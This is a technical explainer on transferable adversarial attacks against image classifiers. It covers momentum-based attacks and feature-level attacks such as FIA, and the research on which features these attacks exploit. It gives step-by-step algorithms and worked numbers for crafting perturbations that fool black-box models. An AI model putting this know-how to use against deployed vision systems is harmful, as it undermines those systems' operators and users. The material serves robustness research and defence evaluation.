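# Transferable adversarial attacks on intrinsic features, and the limits of additive and single-dimensional importance scores

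## Adversarial examples that transfer between models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the input is a photograph and the model is a classifier, which assigns it one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a classifier assign it a label they had chosen. They got AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, to label several unrelated photographs "ostrich" after changes that people could hardly see.

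They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on separate images. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, they altered the digits until a network with two layers of 200 units misread all of them. A smaller network, with two layers of 100 units, misread 20.3% of the same altered digits, but random noise of larger average size caused it no errors. When they altered digits to fool the smaller network instead, the larger one misread only 6.6% of them.

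An attacker computes the altered image on a surrogate model, whose weights and internal values the attacker can read. The attacker's target is the victim model, whose internals are hidden. Transferability is the degree to which images altered on a surrogate also fool victims. The attack success rate measures this as the share of altered images that a given victim misclassifies. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models, the data and other factors.

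### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each position (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. A convolutional classifier passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The layer slides each filter across its input. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and typically replaces a negative sum with zero. Each filter produces a new grid, called a channel, with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern. A layer's channels together form its feature map, and the value at one position in one channel is a neuron.

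ResNet-50, a widely used classifier of this type, has four stages. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the third stage outputs a feature map of 1,024 channels, each 14 by 14, or about 200,000 neurons in total. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. The last layer combines its inputs into one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. Training and attacks also require a loss $J$, a single number that measures how wrong the model is. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class, which is near zero when the model is confidently right and grows as that probability falls.

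The gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel is the slope of the loss as that pixel gets brighter. If the gradient is 0.02, brightening the pixel by 1 raises the loss by about 0.02; if it is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss. An attacker can therefore use the sign of each pixel's gradient to decide whether to brighten or darken it. Gradients can also be taken with respect to neurons in a middle layer, by treating those neurons as the input to the layers above. A neuron's gradient gives the effect of a small rise in that neuron on the loss, or on any class score. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works backwards from the output, so it computes these neuron gradients before the pixel gradients. Both kinds of gradient are local, meaning they describe a tiny change to one value while all the others stay fixed. This limit matters a lot when neuron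 gradients are used to decide which features are important.

### The momentum iterative method

An attack would be trivial if the attacker could change the photograph at will, so a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, limits how much the attacker may change any pixel. The budget is commonly 16 on the scale of 0 to 255.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can do so much. Suppose that a model's output were a plain weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Shift every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. The cap on each pixel is the same for a small image and a large one, but the total grows with $n$, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Random noise achieves little because its pushes mostly cancel.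 Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, and they turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is its true label and $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full perturbation budget at once.

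Deep networks are not actually linear, though, and a slope at the original photograph may be a poor guide 16 units away. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon / T$ and computes a fresh gradient at each. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients, the momentum, and won both attack tracks of the competition that Kurakin and his co-organisers ran. Their method, MI-FGSM, goes like this:

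1. Start from the original image, $x_0 = x$, with an empty total, $g_0 = 0$.
2. Feed the current image $x_t$ to the surrogate and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Divide that gradient by the sum of its absolute values, and add the result to the old total multiplied by a decay factor $\mu$:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

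4. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of the total's sign:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $T$ steps are done.

With a budget of 16 and ten steps, each step is 1.6, so no pixel can change by more than 16 in total. Dong and his co-authors tried decay factors from 0 to 2, and success on other models peaked at around 1, where $g$ is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. A factor of 0 reduces the method to I-FGSM.

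Take an image of three pixels, (100, 150, 200), and suppose that the first gradient is (0.10, −0.06, 0.04). Its absolute values sum to 0.20, so $g_1$ is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and the image becomes (101.6, 148.4, 201.6). Momentum has made no difference yet, because there was nothing to remember. It does at the second update:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image before the update | 101.6 | 148.4 | 201.6 |
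| New gradient | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| New gradient divided by 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Old total $g_1$ | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| New total $g_2$ | 1.0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Image after the update | 103.2 | 146.8 | 200.0 |

Pixel 2 keeps getting darker although its latest gradient points the other way, because the earlier total still outweighs it. I-FGSM would have moved it back to 150.0. Pixel 3 reverses direction, which it would not have done without the division in step 3. The raw gradients 0.04 and −0.01 add up to a positive number, so the first step would have dominated merely because its gradient was larger. Dong et al. normalise the gradients because they noticed that the scale varies from one step to the next.

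Attacks on internal features generally reuse this procedure, but they replace $J$ with a function of a feature map inside the surrogate and flip the sign if the aim is to lower that function.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

Optimising adversarial images for more steps on one network can make them less likely to fool others. Dong and colleagues used Inception-v3, a convolutional network, to alter 1,000 photographs, then tested them on three other networks. With ten steps of I-FGSM, all of the images fooled Inception-v3, but only 16.2% to 22.8% fooled the others. One-step FGSM was less successful on Inception-v3 (72.3%) but more successful on the other three (25.3% to 28.2%). As the number of I-FGSM steps rose from one to ten, success on the other networks gradually fell.

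This is much like overfitting in ordinary training. Dong and his co-authors compare the surrogate to the training data and the victim to the test set. They explain it in terms of decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where a model's label changes. Models that learn the same task end up with similar boundaries around a given photograph, but each also has pockets of error that the others lack. An attack that greedily follows the latest gradient easily ends up in one of those pockets.

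Momentum is supposed to carry the image past them. It raised success on the three other networks to between 35.6% and 48.8%, with Inception-v3 still at 100%, and successive updates did point in more similar directions than under I-FGSM. These results are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it, because the paper mentions another possible explanation, which is that steadier directions make the whole perturbation larger. In the three-pixel image, two steps of I-FGSM would have moved the pixels by (3.2, 0, 0), since the second step reversed the first for two of them, while MI-FGSM has moved them by (3.2, −3.2, 0). Both stay within the per-pixel limit, but MI-FGSM has changed the image more, so attacks with the same limit can add different amounts of noise.

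Another remedy is to attack several surrogates together. When Dong and his co-authors averaged the class scores of three networks and attacked the average, 87.9% of the images fooled the held-out Inception-v3. Attacking any one of the three networks alone produced images that fooled it between 53.6% and 69.8% of the time. They suggest that an image which fools several models may have captured an "intrinsic direction" that works on models in general. Attacks on intrinsic features aim for similar transfer with a single surrogate. They target features that belong to the depicted object and that different models are assumed to share.

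### The standard test and what its numbers count

Test conditions have largely converged. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred attacks under one protocol. For untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success, it uses 1,000 images compatible with ImageNet (the standard collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 classes), a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. The fractions are the same 16 and 1.6 on a scale where full brightness is 1. The usual surrogate is ResNet-50. The victims are three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (networks that cut the image into patches and learn how the patches relate) and five defences. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

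| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 28.1 | 14.5 |

Of 1,000 images altered with MI-FGSM using ResNet-50, 999 fooled ResNet-50 itself, 579 fooled the convolutional VGG-16 and 145 fooled ViT, a transformer. FGSM did slightly better on VGG-16 than on the network it was computed on. The low figure for ViT is due more to MI-FGSM than to ViT, since OPS, an attack that applies random transformations and perturbations while computing the alteration, fooled ViT 90.6% of the time, also using ResNet-50. MI-FGSM is the baseline in this field, and most of the feature-level attacks in the benchmark build on it.

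Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of altered images that the victim mislabels, so an image that the victim would have mislabelled anyway counts as a success. Against their adversarially trained model, which learned from adversarial examples with the correct labels attached, I-FGSM scores 39.7%, FGSM 40.0% and MI-FGSM 40.6%. These attacks differ too much in strength to score so similarly, and the likeliest reason is that most of the 40% are errors the model makes on clean photographs. Dong and his co-authors avoided this problem by using only images that all their models classified correctly. The benchmark's average for MI-FGSM is 38.3%, but that includes the 99.9% success rate on the surrogate itself, and without it the average is about 33%.

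*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia et al., 2023) defines a different measure, the fooling rate, which is the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images fool the surrogate, 300 of those also fool the victim, and 50 others fool only the victim. The fooling rate is 300/500, or 60%, while the attack success rate is 350/1,000, or 35%. The two rates are nearly equal for MI-FGSM, because almost every image fools the surrogate, but they can differ widely for a weak attack such as FGSM.

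The images come from the 2017 competition, for which Kurakin and colleagues collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final scoring. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework that uses human viewers to test whether altered images look real, does not use the set, partly because some of the pictures carry watermarks or look edited before any attack, and partly because the clean images should be easy for the victim model to classify, so that attackers get no successes "for free".

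A budget of 16 is also large. In *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), a conventional attack built on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, succeeded on 5.2% of images at a budget of 4, 15.4% at 8 and 43.4% at 16. As the budget rose from 4 to 16, the structural similarity between the altered image and the original, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.86 to 0.60. Much of the success in the standard test therefore depends on changes that a careful viewer might well notice.

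### Why defenders measure transfer

A company that runs a classifier usually keeps the weights private and may limit how often outsiders can query it. Transfer attacks need neither weights nor queries. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes black-box attacks, which assume little or no knowledge of the system, as the most practical kind and lists transfer as one way to carry them out. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) describes transfer attacks on commercial cloud services, which were tested through the ordinary paid interface and disclosed to the companies concerned.

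Measuring transfer also exposes defences that only look strong. Some defences make a model's gradients useless to an attacker but leave its decision boundaries roughly where they were, which Kurakin and his co-authors call gradient masking. Attacks computed directly on such a model fail, but attacks computed on an ordinary surrogate often succeed because the surrogate's gradients are still usable. A defender who tests only with the model's own gradients will therefore overestimate its robustness.

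In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), images altered using adversarially trained surrogate models consistently lowered target models' accuracy more than images altered using ordinary surrogates. The effect was most pronounced when the target was also adversarially trained. A developer who publishes an adversarially trained model may therefore be giving attackers a better surrogate for attacking other people's models.

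## What "intrinsic features" means

Attacks on intrinsic features rest on an argument from *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced an attack called FIA. Classifiers pick up any signal that raises their accuracy. Part of that signal comes from the object in the photograph, and different models will all learn it. The rest consists of "noisy" features, which one model uses and others don't. An attack that distorts a feature map indiscriminately mostly overfits to the noisy features. FIA averages gradients over randomly masked copies of the image to try to identify the object's features, then aims its changes at those.

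The argument has four premises:

1. Photographs contain features that belong to the depicted object.
2. Different models learn the same ones.
3. These features dominate the models' decisions, so damaging them changes the label.
4. A perturbation within the budget can damage them.

It also needs the noisy features to differ from model to model, since otherwise damaging them would transfer too.

### Intrinsic, semantic, robust, predictive and salient

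Wang, Guo and colleagues use "intrinsic", "object-aware", "important" and "critical" more or less interchangeably. Several nearby terms mean different things:

| Term | What a feature must do to qualify |
|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlate with the true label |
| Robust | Still correlate with the true label after the worst change that the budget allows |
| Semantic | Correspond to something a person would name in the picture |
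| Salient | Get a high score from an explanation method, for one model and one image |
| Intrinsic | Belong to the depicted object and be in use by different models |

Grass in photographs of cows is a predictive and semantic feature, but it isn't intrinsic because it isn't part of the cow. The cow's ear is intrinsic, even though it won't be salient for a model that classifies cows by the muzzle.

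Wang, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, combine several of these meanings, describing robust features as predictive, resistant to perturbation, tied to the image's meaning and consistent across models. Part of their evidence comes from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to draw a heat map of the regions supporting a class. When they added random noise to a picture of a black swan, ResNet-50's heat map moved from the feathers to the neck, head and beak. Three networks also produced similar maps for a real-world photograph. But a heat map only shows location, so two networks could have the same map even if one used the curve of the neck and the other used its colour.

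### Predictive features that people cannot see

The hard case for this argument is a feature that is predictive and shared but invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such features are common, and gave definitions precise enough to test. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

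$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

and $\gamma$-robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations and the infimum picks the most harmful one. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

Suppose "furriness" has an average correlation of 0.9 with the label, and the budget lets an attacker lower it by 0.2. The correlation is still 0.7 in the worst case, so furriness is robust. A faint pixel pattern has a correlation of 0.6, but the attacker can lower it by 1.5, to −0.9. Both features help an ordinary classifier, but under attack the pattern points to the wrong class.

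To find out whether real datasets contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled a training set:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes a standard model classify the image as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new model on the result and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

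In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule that gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so a model that learned from the visible objects would get ordinary test photographs wrong. The new models still did far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They must have learned something in the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

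Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and added a variant that Preetum Nakkiran had proposed in 2019. They computed perturbations that fooled one model but left its retrained copies, which differed only in their random starting weights, at the original label. Models that trained on those images learned almost nothing useful. These are the test accuracies, in percent:

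| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas et al. | CIFAR-10, Crawford et al. | Reduced ImageNet, Ilyas et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random new label | 63.3 | 62.0 | 87.9 |
| Altered, fixed new label | 43.7 | 33.4 | 64.4 |
| Altered not to transfer, random new label | – | 11.3 | – |
| Altered not to transfer, fixed new label | – | 7.8 | – |

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should count as features. If they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. On CIFAR-10 they are clearly less useful, giving 63.3% accuracy compared with 95.3% for natural features, though some of that gap may arise because the perturbations contain too narrow a selection of features.

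The more serious problem for the argument behind FIA is that these features seem to be shared. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-label images they altered using a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often attacks transferred from the ResNet-50 to an ordinary model of that architecture. Five architectures is a small sample, but the test doesn't use attack success to decide what counts as shared.

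Ilyas and colleagues argued that non-robust features are in the data, so any two models are likely to learn similar ones, and that attacks transfer for this reason. Wang, Guo and colleagues cite this work for the existence of noisy features but add that such features are model-specific, which is nearly the opposite view. Wang, Chou and colleagues also cite it when they describe non-robust features as varying across models. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an attack can transfer well without changing anything a person would call part of the object.

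Each relabelled image still showed its original object, but the standard model gave it the new label. This is also evidence against the premise that object features dominate decisions, at least if those features are the visible ones.

### Weaknesses that belong to one model

Model-specific weaknesses do exist, and Ilyas and colleagues never ruled them out. Crawford and colleagues call examples that exploit them "adversarial bugs". These don't transfer between models, and they are also less stable than ordinary adversarial examples under the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. After these changes, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label, compared with only 3.9% of the bugs. Another 85.7% of the bugs went back to the correct label.

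They then estimated how often ordinary attacks produce bugs by measuring how far each perturbation moved the average output of four retrained copies, divided by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful examples scored below 0.1, compared with 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The measure is a transfer test, so it can't independently explain transfer, but the retraining and augmentation results support it.

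If this holds for larger images, bugs specific to a single training run should be rare at the usual budget of 16. In the standard test, conventional attacks still lost much of their power at that budget when transferred to another architecture. So the "model-specific" features that limit transfer are probably specific to an architecture or a way of training, and may well be predictive features that the victim doesn't use.

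### Whether features belong to the image at all

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a dataset containing only robust features. They started from unrelated images and adjusted each one until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained model produced similar activations for that image and a chosen photograph. Ordinary training on these images produced a partly robust model.

When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new model scored 42.2% under attack at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained model scored 61.6%. Most successful attacks on the new model at 8/255 were not bugs, so non-robust features had apparently come back. Crawford and colleagues ran the procedure again using the new model, and the images it produced looked like those from a standard model. They concluded that a dataset does not uniquely define its features, because features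 depend on how a model processes the input.

They also cite *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) as evidence that robust and non-robust features are entangled, and that a model can build robust features out of many non-robust ones. If so, nobody could identify a photograph's intrinsic features from the photograph alone, and could at most list the features that models of a certain kind extract from it.

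### Adversarially trained surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* offers the most direct support for sharing. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa adversarially trained 36 architectures, then chose four small ones as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They used each surrogate to alter 2,000 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16, with a momentum attack that replaces the usual gradient with integrated gradients. These add up a pixel's gradients as the image brightens from black and multiply the result by the pixel's value. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, so lower means better transfer. The first row averages the accuracies the paper lists for each victim on clean images.

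| Images | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Altered on ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Altered on adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of both ordinary and adversarially trained victims by 51 to 52 percentage points. Attacks built on ordinary surrogates lowered it by 45 points for ordinary victims but only 16 for adversarially trained ones. The distinction between robust and non-robust features predicts this gap, because adversarial training discourages a model from using fragile patterns, so an attack that mainly alters those patterns has little effect on it. Against ordinary victims, though, adversarially trained surrogates were only about six points more effective, and ordinary surrogates worked better against some closely related models.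 An ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 cut it to 12.0%. EfficientNet and the vision transformers had similar exceptions. Related ordinary models therefore share many features, which need not be robust.

To explain the advantage, Awad and his co-authors compared integrated gradients for the two versions of DenseNet-121. On a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version gave weight to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version gave weight to feather texture and patches of background. They infer that adversarial training moves models towards meaningful features, which different models share. This is plausible, but they inspected only a few images and didn't measure how far the maps of different models overlap. They also didn't test whether the attacks fooled the victim models by damaging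 the highlighted regions. Perhaps the advantage arises instead because attacking an adversarially trained surrogate takes larger, more coherent changes, which would hurt almost any classifier.

Robustness is also hard to reconcile with the premise that a small perturbation can damage intrinsic features. By definition, an attack within the budget can weaken a robust feature but can't, on average, turn it against the true label. These surrogates avoid the problem because they were trained with a budget of only 2. A direct attack at a budget of 5 already cut the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 from 63.5% to 8.1%, so its features are far from robust at a budget of 16. Wang, Chou and colleagues instead cover the object's features with robust features of a different class. They acknowledge that people can see such features, so they have to work separately on making the result less conspicuous.

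### Classifiers with hand-designed features

If transfer depends on what models learn, a classifier that learns no visual features should be hard to fool with transferred attacks. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a fixed method that predates deep learning. A gradient is the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. HOG converts an image to grey, divides it into cells of, say, 8 by 8 pixels, and records how strong the edges in each cell are in each of several directions. A conventional classifier then uses only these records.

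They used VGG-16 to alter CIFAR-10 images and tested four conventional classifiers on them in eight settings, seven with a budget of 4/255 and one with 8/255. At 4/255, FGSM lowered the classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, compared with 14.4% for AlexNet. They concluded that hand-designed features give no protection.

The numbers need care, because Hsain and his co-authors attacked the training set and apparently scored the classifiers on the same images. AlexNet's clean score of 90% matches its training accuracy, and its test accuracy was 84%. For one HOG setting they also report cross-validation, which scores a classifier on images held out of its training:

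| Classifier | Clean, held-out images | Clean, main experiment | FGSM at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |

Three of the four classifiers scored about as well on attacked images as on clean images they had not been trained on. Much of their drop in accuracy may just come from losing memorised answers, which any disturbance could cause. The linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries, had memorised almost nothing, so its fall from 42.0% to 27.4% is the best evidence here of real transfer.

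Even this drop may not come from shared object features, because HOG records edges everywhere, including in the background. FGSM also did more damage than a ten-step attack in all 32 combinations of classifier and setting. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the longer attack overfits to VGG-16's high-level features. But FGSM may also disturb more edges, because it changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. They don't report a comparison with random noise of the same size, which would help to separate these explanations.

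### Defining "intrinsic" without attack success

If "intrinsic" only means "transfers when damaged", then the claim that attacks transfer because they damage intrinsic features is true by definition and explains nothing. Wang, Guo and colleagues come close to this circular reasoning. They used success rates to choose which layer to attack, then cited FIA's success as evidence that it had located the object's critical features.

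Sharing can be tested in other ways, such as relabelled training. To test separately whether a feature belongs to the object, a researcher could have people outline the object by hand and then check how much of the feature's response depends on pixels inside the outline. None of these studies applied both tests to the features that FIA selects.

FIA instead relies on a feature's gradient staying consistent when random pixels are removed. The augmentation results give some reason to doubt this approach, since the model usually still predicted the attacker's label for ordinary adversarial images after random flips, crops and colour changes. These changes differ from random masking, and the model had trained with them, but the results show that a signal can survive random changes without belonging to the depicted object.

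## Disrupting features weighted by averaged gradients

FIA gives each neuron in one of the surrogate's feature maps an importance weight. Wang, Guo and colleagues designed it to address the weaknesses of earlier feature-level attacks, which used either no such weights or a crude substitute.

### Maximising the distance between feature maps

In *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018) proposed TAP, an attack that follows I-FGSM but adds two terms to the usual loss. The first is the distance between the feature maps of the clean and altered images, summed over many layers. Before measuring this distance, TAP scales each feature map to the range 0 to 1 and takes the square root of every value. Values of 0.01 and 0.81 become 0.1 and 0.9, so the largest activations dominate less. The second term rewards smooth perturbations, in which neighbouring pixels change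 together, because convolutions tend to average away isolated changes.

Zhou and his co-authors reasoned that a large distance in the middle of a network will probably become a large distance at the output, and so a wrong label. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, TAP cut Inception-v4's accuracy from 97.6% to 22.1%, while I-FGSM cut it to 67.7% and MI-FGSM to 47.3%. With VGG-16 as surrogate, TAP did slightly worse than I-FGSM, leaving accuracy at 28.1% rather than 24.5%. They suggest that the distance term helps by supplying gradients where those of the ordinary loss have almost vanished in a deep network, which is less of a problem in the shallower VGG-16. This can't be the whole explanation, because I-FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient moves a pixel as far as a large one unless it is rounded to zero.

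TAP still uses the ordinary loss, so it has some information about which class to move away from. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, removed even that. Their attack, NRDM, uses one layer $k$ and maximises only

$$\mathcal{L}_{NRDM} = \| f_k(x^{adv}) - f_k(x) \|_2$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the feature map that layer $k$ computes from image $x$. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. At the original photograph this distance is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow, so NRDM first adds random noise to the image.

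A pattern in older attacks partly motivated attacks that distort features. As I-FGSM took more steps and overfitted to Inception-v3, it distorted that network's features less, whereas the distortion from MI-FGSM stayed high. NRDM needs no labels, so it also works on models that don't classify whole images. At a budget of 16, it cut the average precision of RetinaNet, which locates objects in a picture, from 53.8% to 5.2%.

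The drawback is that distance has no sign. Squaring the NRDM objective doesn't change which image maximises it, and the gradient of the squared distance with respect to the feature map is

$$2\,\big(f_k(x^{adv}) - f_k(x)\big)$$

NRDM's objective pushes each neuron further in the direction it has already moved. Suppose a neuron supports the class "dog", and the initial noise raises its activation slightly in a photograph of a dog. The objective then pushes the activation higher, which strengthens the evidence for the true class. NRDM can still succeed, because a clean photograph usually gives its true class a high score already, and most large disturbances probably lower that score. But some of the perturbation budget may go into changes that help the classifier.

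### Splitting features by how active they are

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, tried to control the direction in which features were disrupted. They started from the observation that attacks on the final output leave much of the original picture intact inside the network. Images reconstructed from the feature maps of attacked photographs closely resembled those reconstructed from the clean photographs. They also attacked a captioning system built from a fine-tuned Inception-v3, using only the original Inception-v3 to create the attacks. On a measure of agreement with captions written by people, the system scored 103.2 on clean images, between 47 and 49 under output attacks, and 4.9 under FDA, close to its score of 2.8 on pure noise.

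FDA lowers neurons that support the current prediction and raises the rest. To decide which are which, it compares each neuron with the mean across all channels at the same position in the clean image. For a single layer, it maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{FDA} = \log \big\| f_k(x^{adv})_{\text{low}} \big\|_2 - \log \big\| f_k(x^{adv})_{\text{high}} \big\|_2$$

where "high" covers the neurons that were above their local mean in the clean image and "low" covers those below it. Take a feature map with three channels and one position, holding the values (6, 2, 1). The mean is 3, so FDA tries to lower the 6 and raise the 2 and the 1. Moving to (4, 3, 2) raises the objective from −0.99 to −0.10. The original attack adds up this objective over all of the network's layers.

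FDA's rule treats a high activation as support for the prediction, which Ganeshan and colleagues admit is only a usable approximation. A neuron that responds to wheels may be very active in a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle. If that neuron counts against "dog", FDA will lower its activation and make the classifier more confident in the right answer. Wang, Guo and colleagues similarly object that a mean across channels can't filter out model-specific information.

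### Averaging gradients over masked copies

FIA measures a neuron's importance by its effect on the true class's score. The simplest measure of this effect is the gradient of the score with respect to the neuron's activation. The gradient already corrects FDA's mistake with the wheels, because it can be negative even when the neuron is active.

Wang, Guo and colleagues found these raw gradients noisy, with large values in parts of the picture away from the object. They attributed the noise to features specific to the surrogate, and tried to remove it by averaging. The full attack works like this:

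1. Make 30 copies of the clean photograph. In each copy, set every pixel value to zero with probability $p_d$, usually 0.3, choosing at random each time.
2. Feed each copy to the surrogate and compute the gradient of the true class's score with respect to every neuron in layer $k$.
3. Add up the 30 gradients for each neuron, then divide all the sums by the same number so that the squares of the results add up to 1. The result is the aggregate gradient:

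$$\Delta = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{30} \frac{\partial\, l(x \odot M_n,\, y)}{\partial f_k(x \odot M_n)}$$

4. Hold $\Delta$ fixed and use MI-FGSM to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{FIA}(x^{adv}) = \sum \big( \Delta \odot f_k(x^{adv}) \big)$$

Here $l$ is the true class's score before it is converted into a probability, $M_n$ is a random grid of zeros and ones the same size as the image, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $C$ is the square root of the sum of the squared gradient sums. The mask sets about 45,000 values to zero in each copy of a 224 by 224 colour photograph. The attack uses the masked copies only to compute the weights, then perturbs the complete photograph with the usual budget and number of steps.

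Four copies and three neurons are enough to show what the averaging does:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, copy 1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient, copy 2 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Gradient, copy 3 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gradient, copy 4 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Sum | 3.2 | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| Weight (sum divided by 4.0) | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

Neuron C has the largest gradient in every copy, so an attack using a single copy would concentrate on it. But the sign of that gradient depends on which pixels are missing, so C's gradients cancel in the average and it gets no weight. Neurons A and B keep their weights because their gradients barely change between copies.

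Wang, Guo and colleagues expect object features to behave like A and B, because random masking preserves a picture's layout and general texture. They expect model-specific features to behave like C. However, all 30 gradients come from the same surrogate. Averaging can cancel whatever varies with the missing pixels, but a feature peculiar to the surrogate keeps its full weight if the surrogate relies on it in every masked copy.

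Dividing by $C$ makes the weights easier to compare between images but doesn't affect the attack, because MI-FGSM normalises the gradient at every step. The altered image depends only on the weights' signs and relative sizes, so multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change it.

### What the weighted loss rewards

Suppose that neurons A and B have the values (2, 1) in the clean photograph, with the weights 0.8 and −0.6 from the table. The FIA loss is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. Now compare two possible changes:

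| | Neuron values | FIA loss | NRDM distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| First change | (1, 1.5) | −0.1 | 1.12 |
| Second change | (3, 0.5) | 2.1 | 1.12 |

The first change lowers a neuron that supports the true class and raises one that opposes it. The second does the reverse. NRDM scores the two changes the same because both are equally far from the clean values, but FIA scores the first much better.

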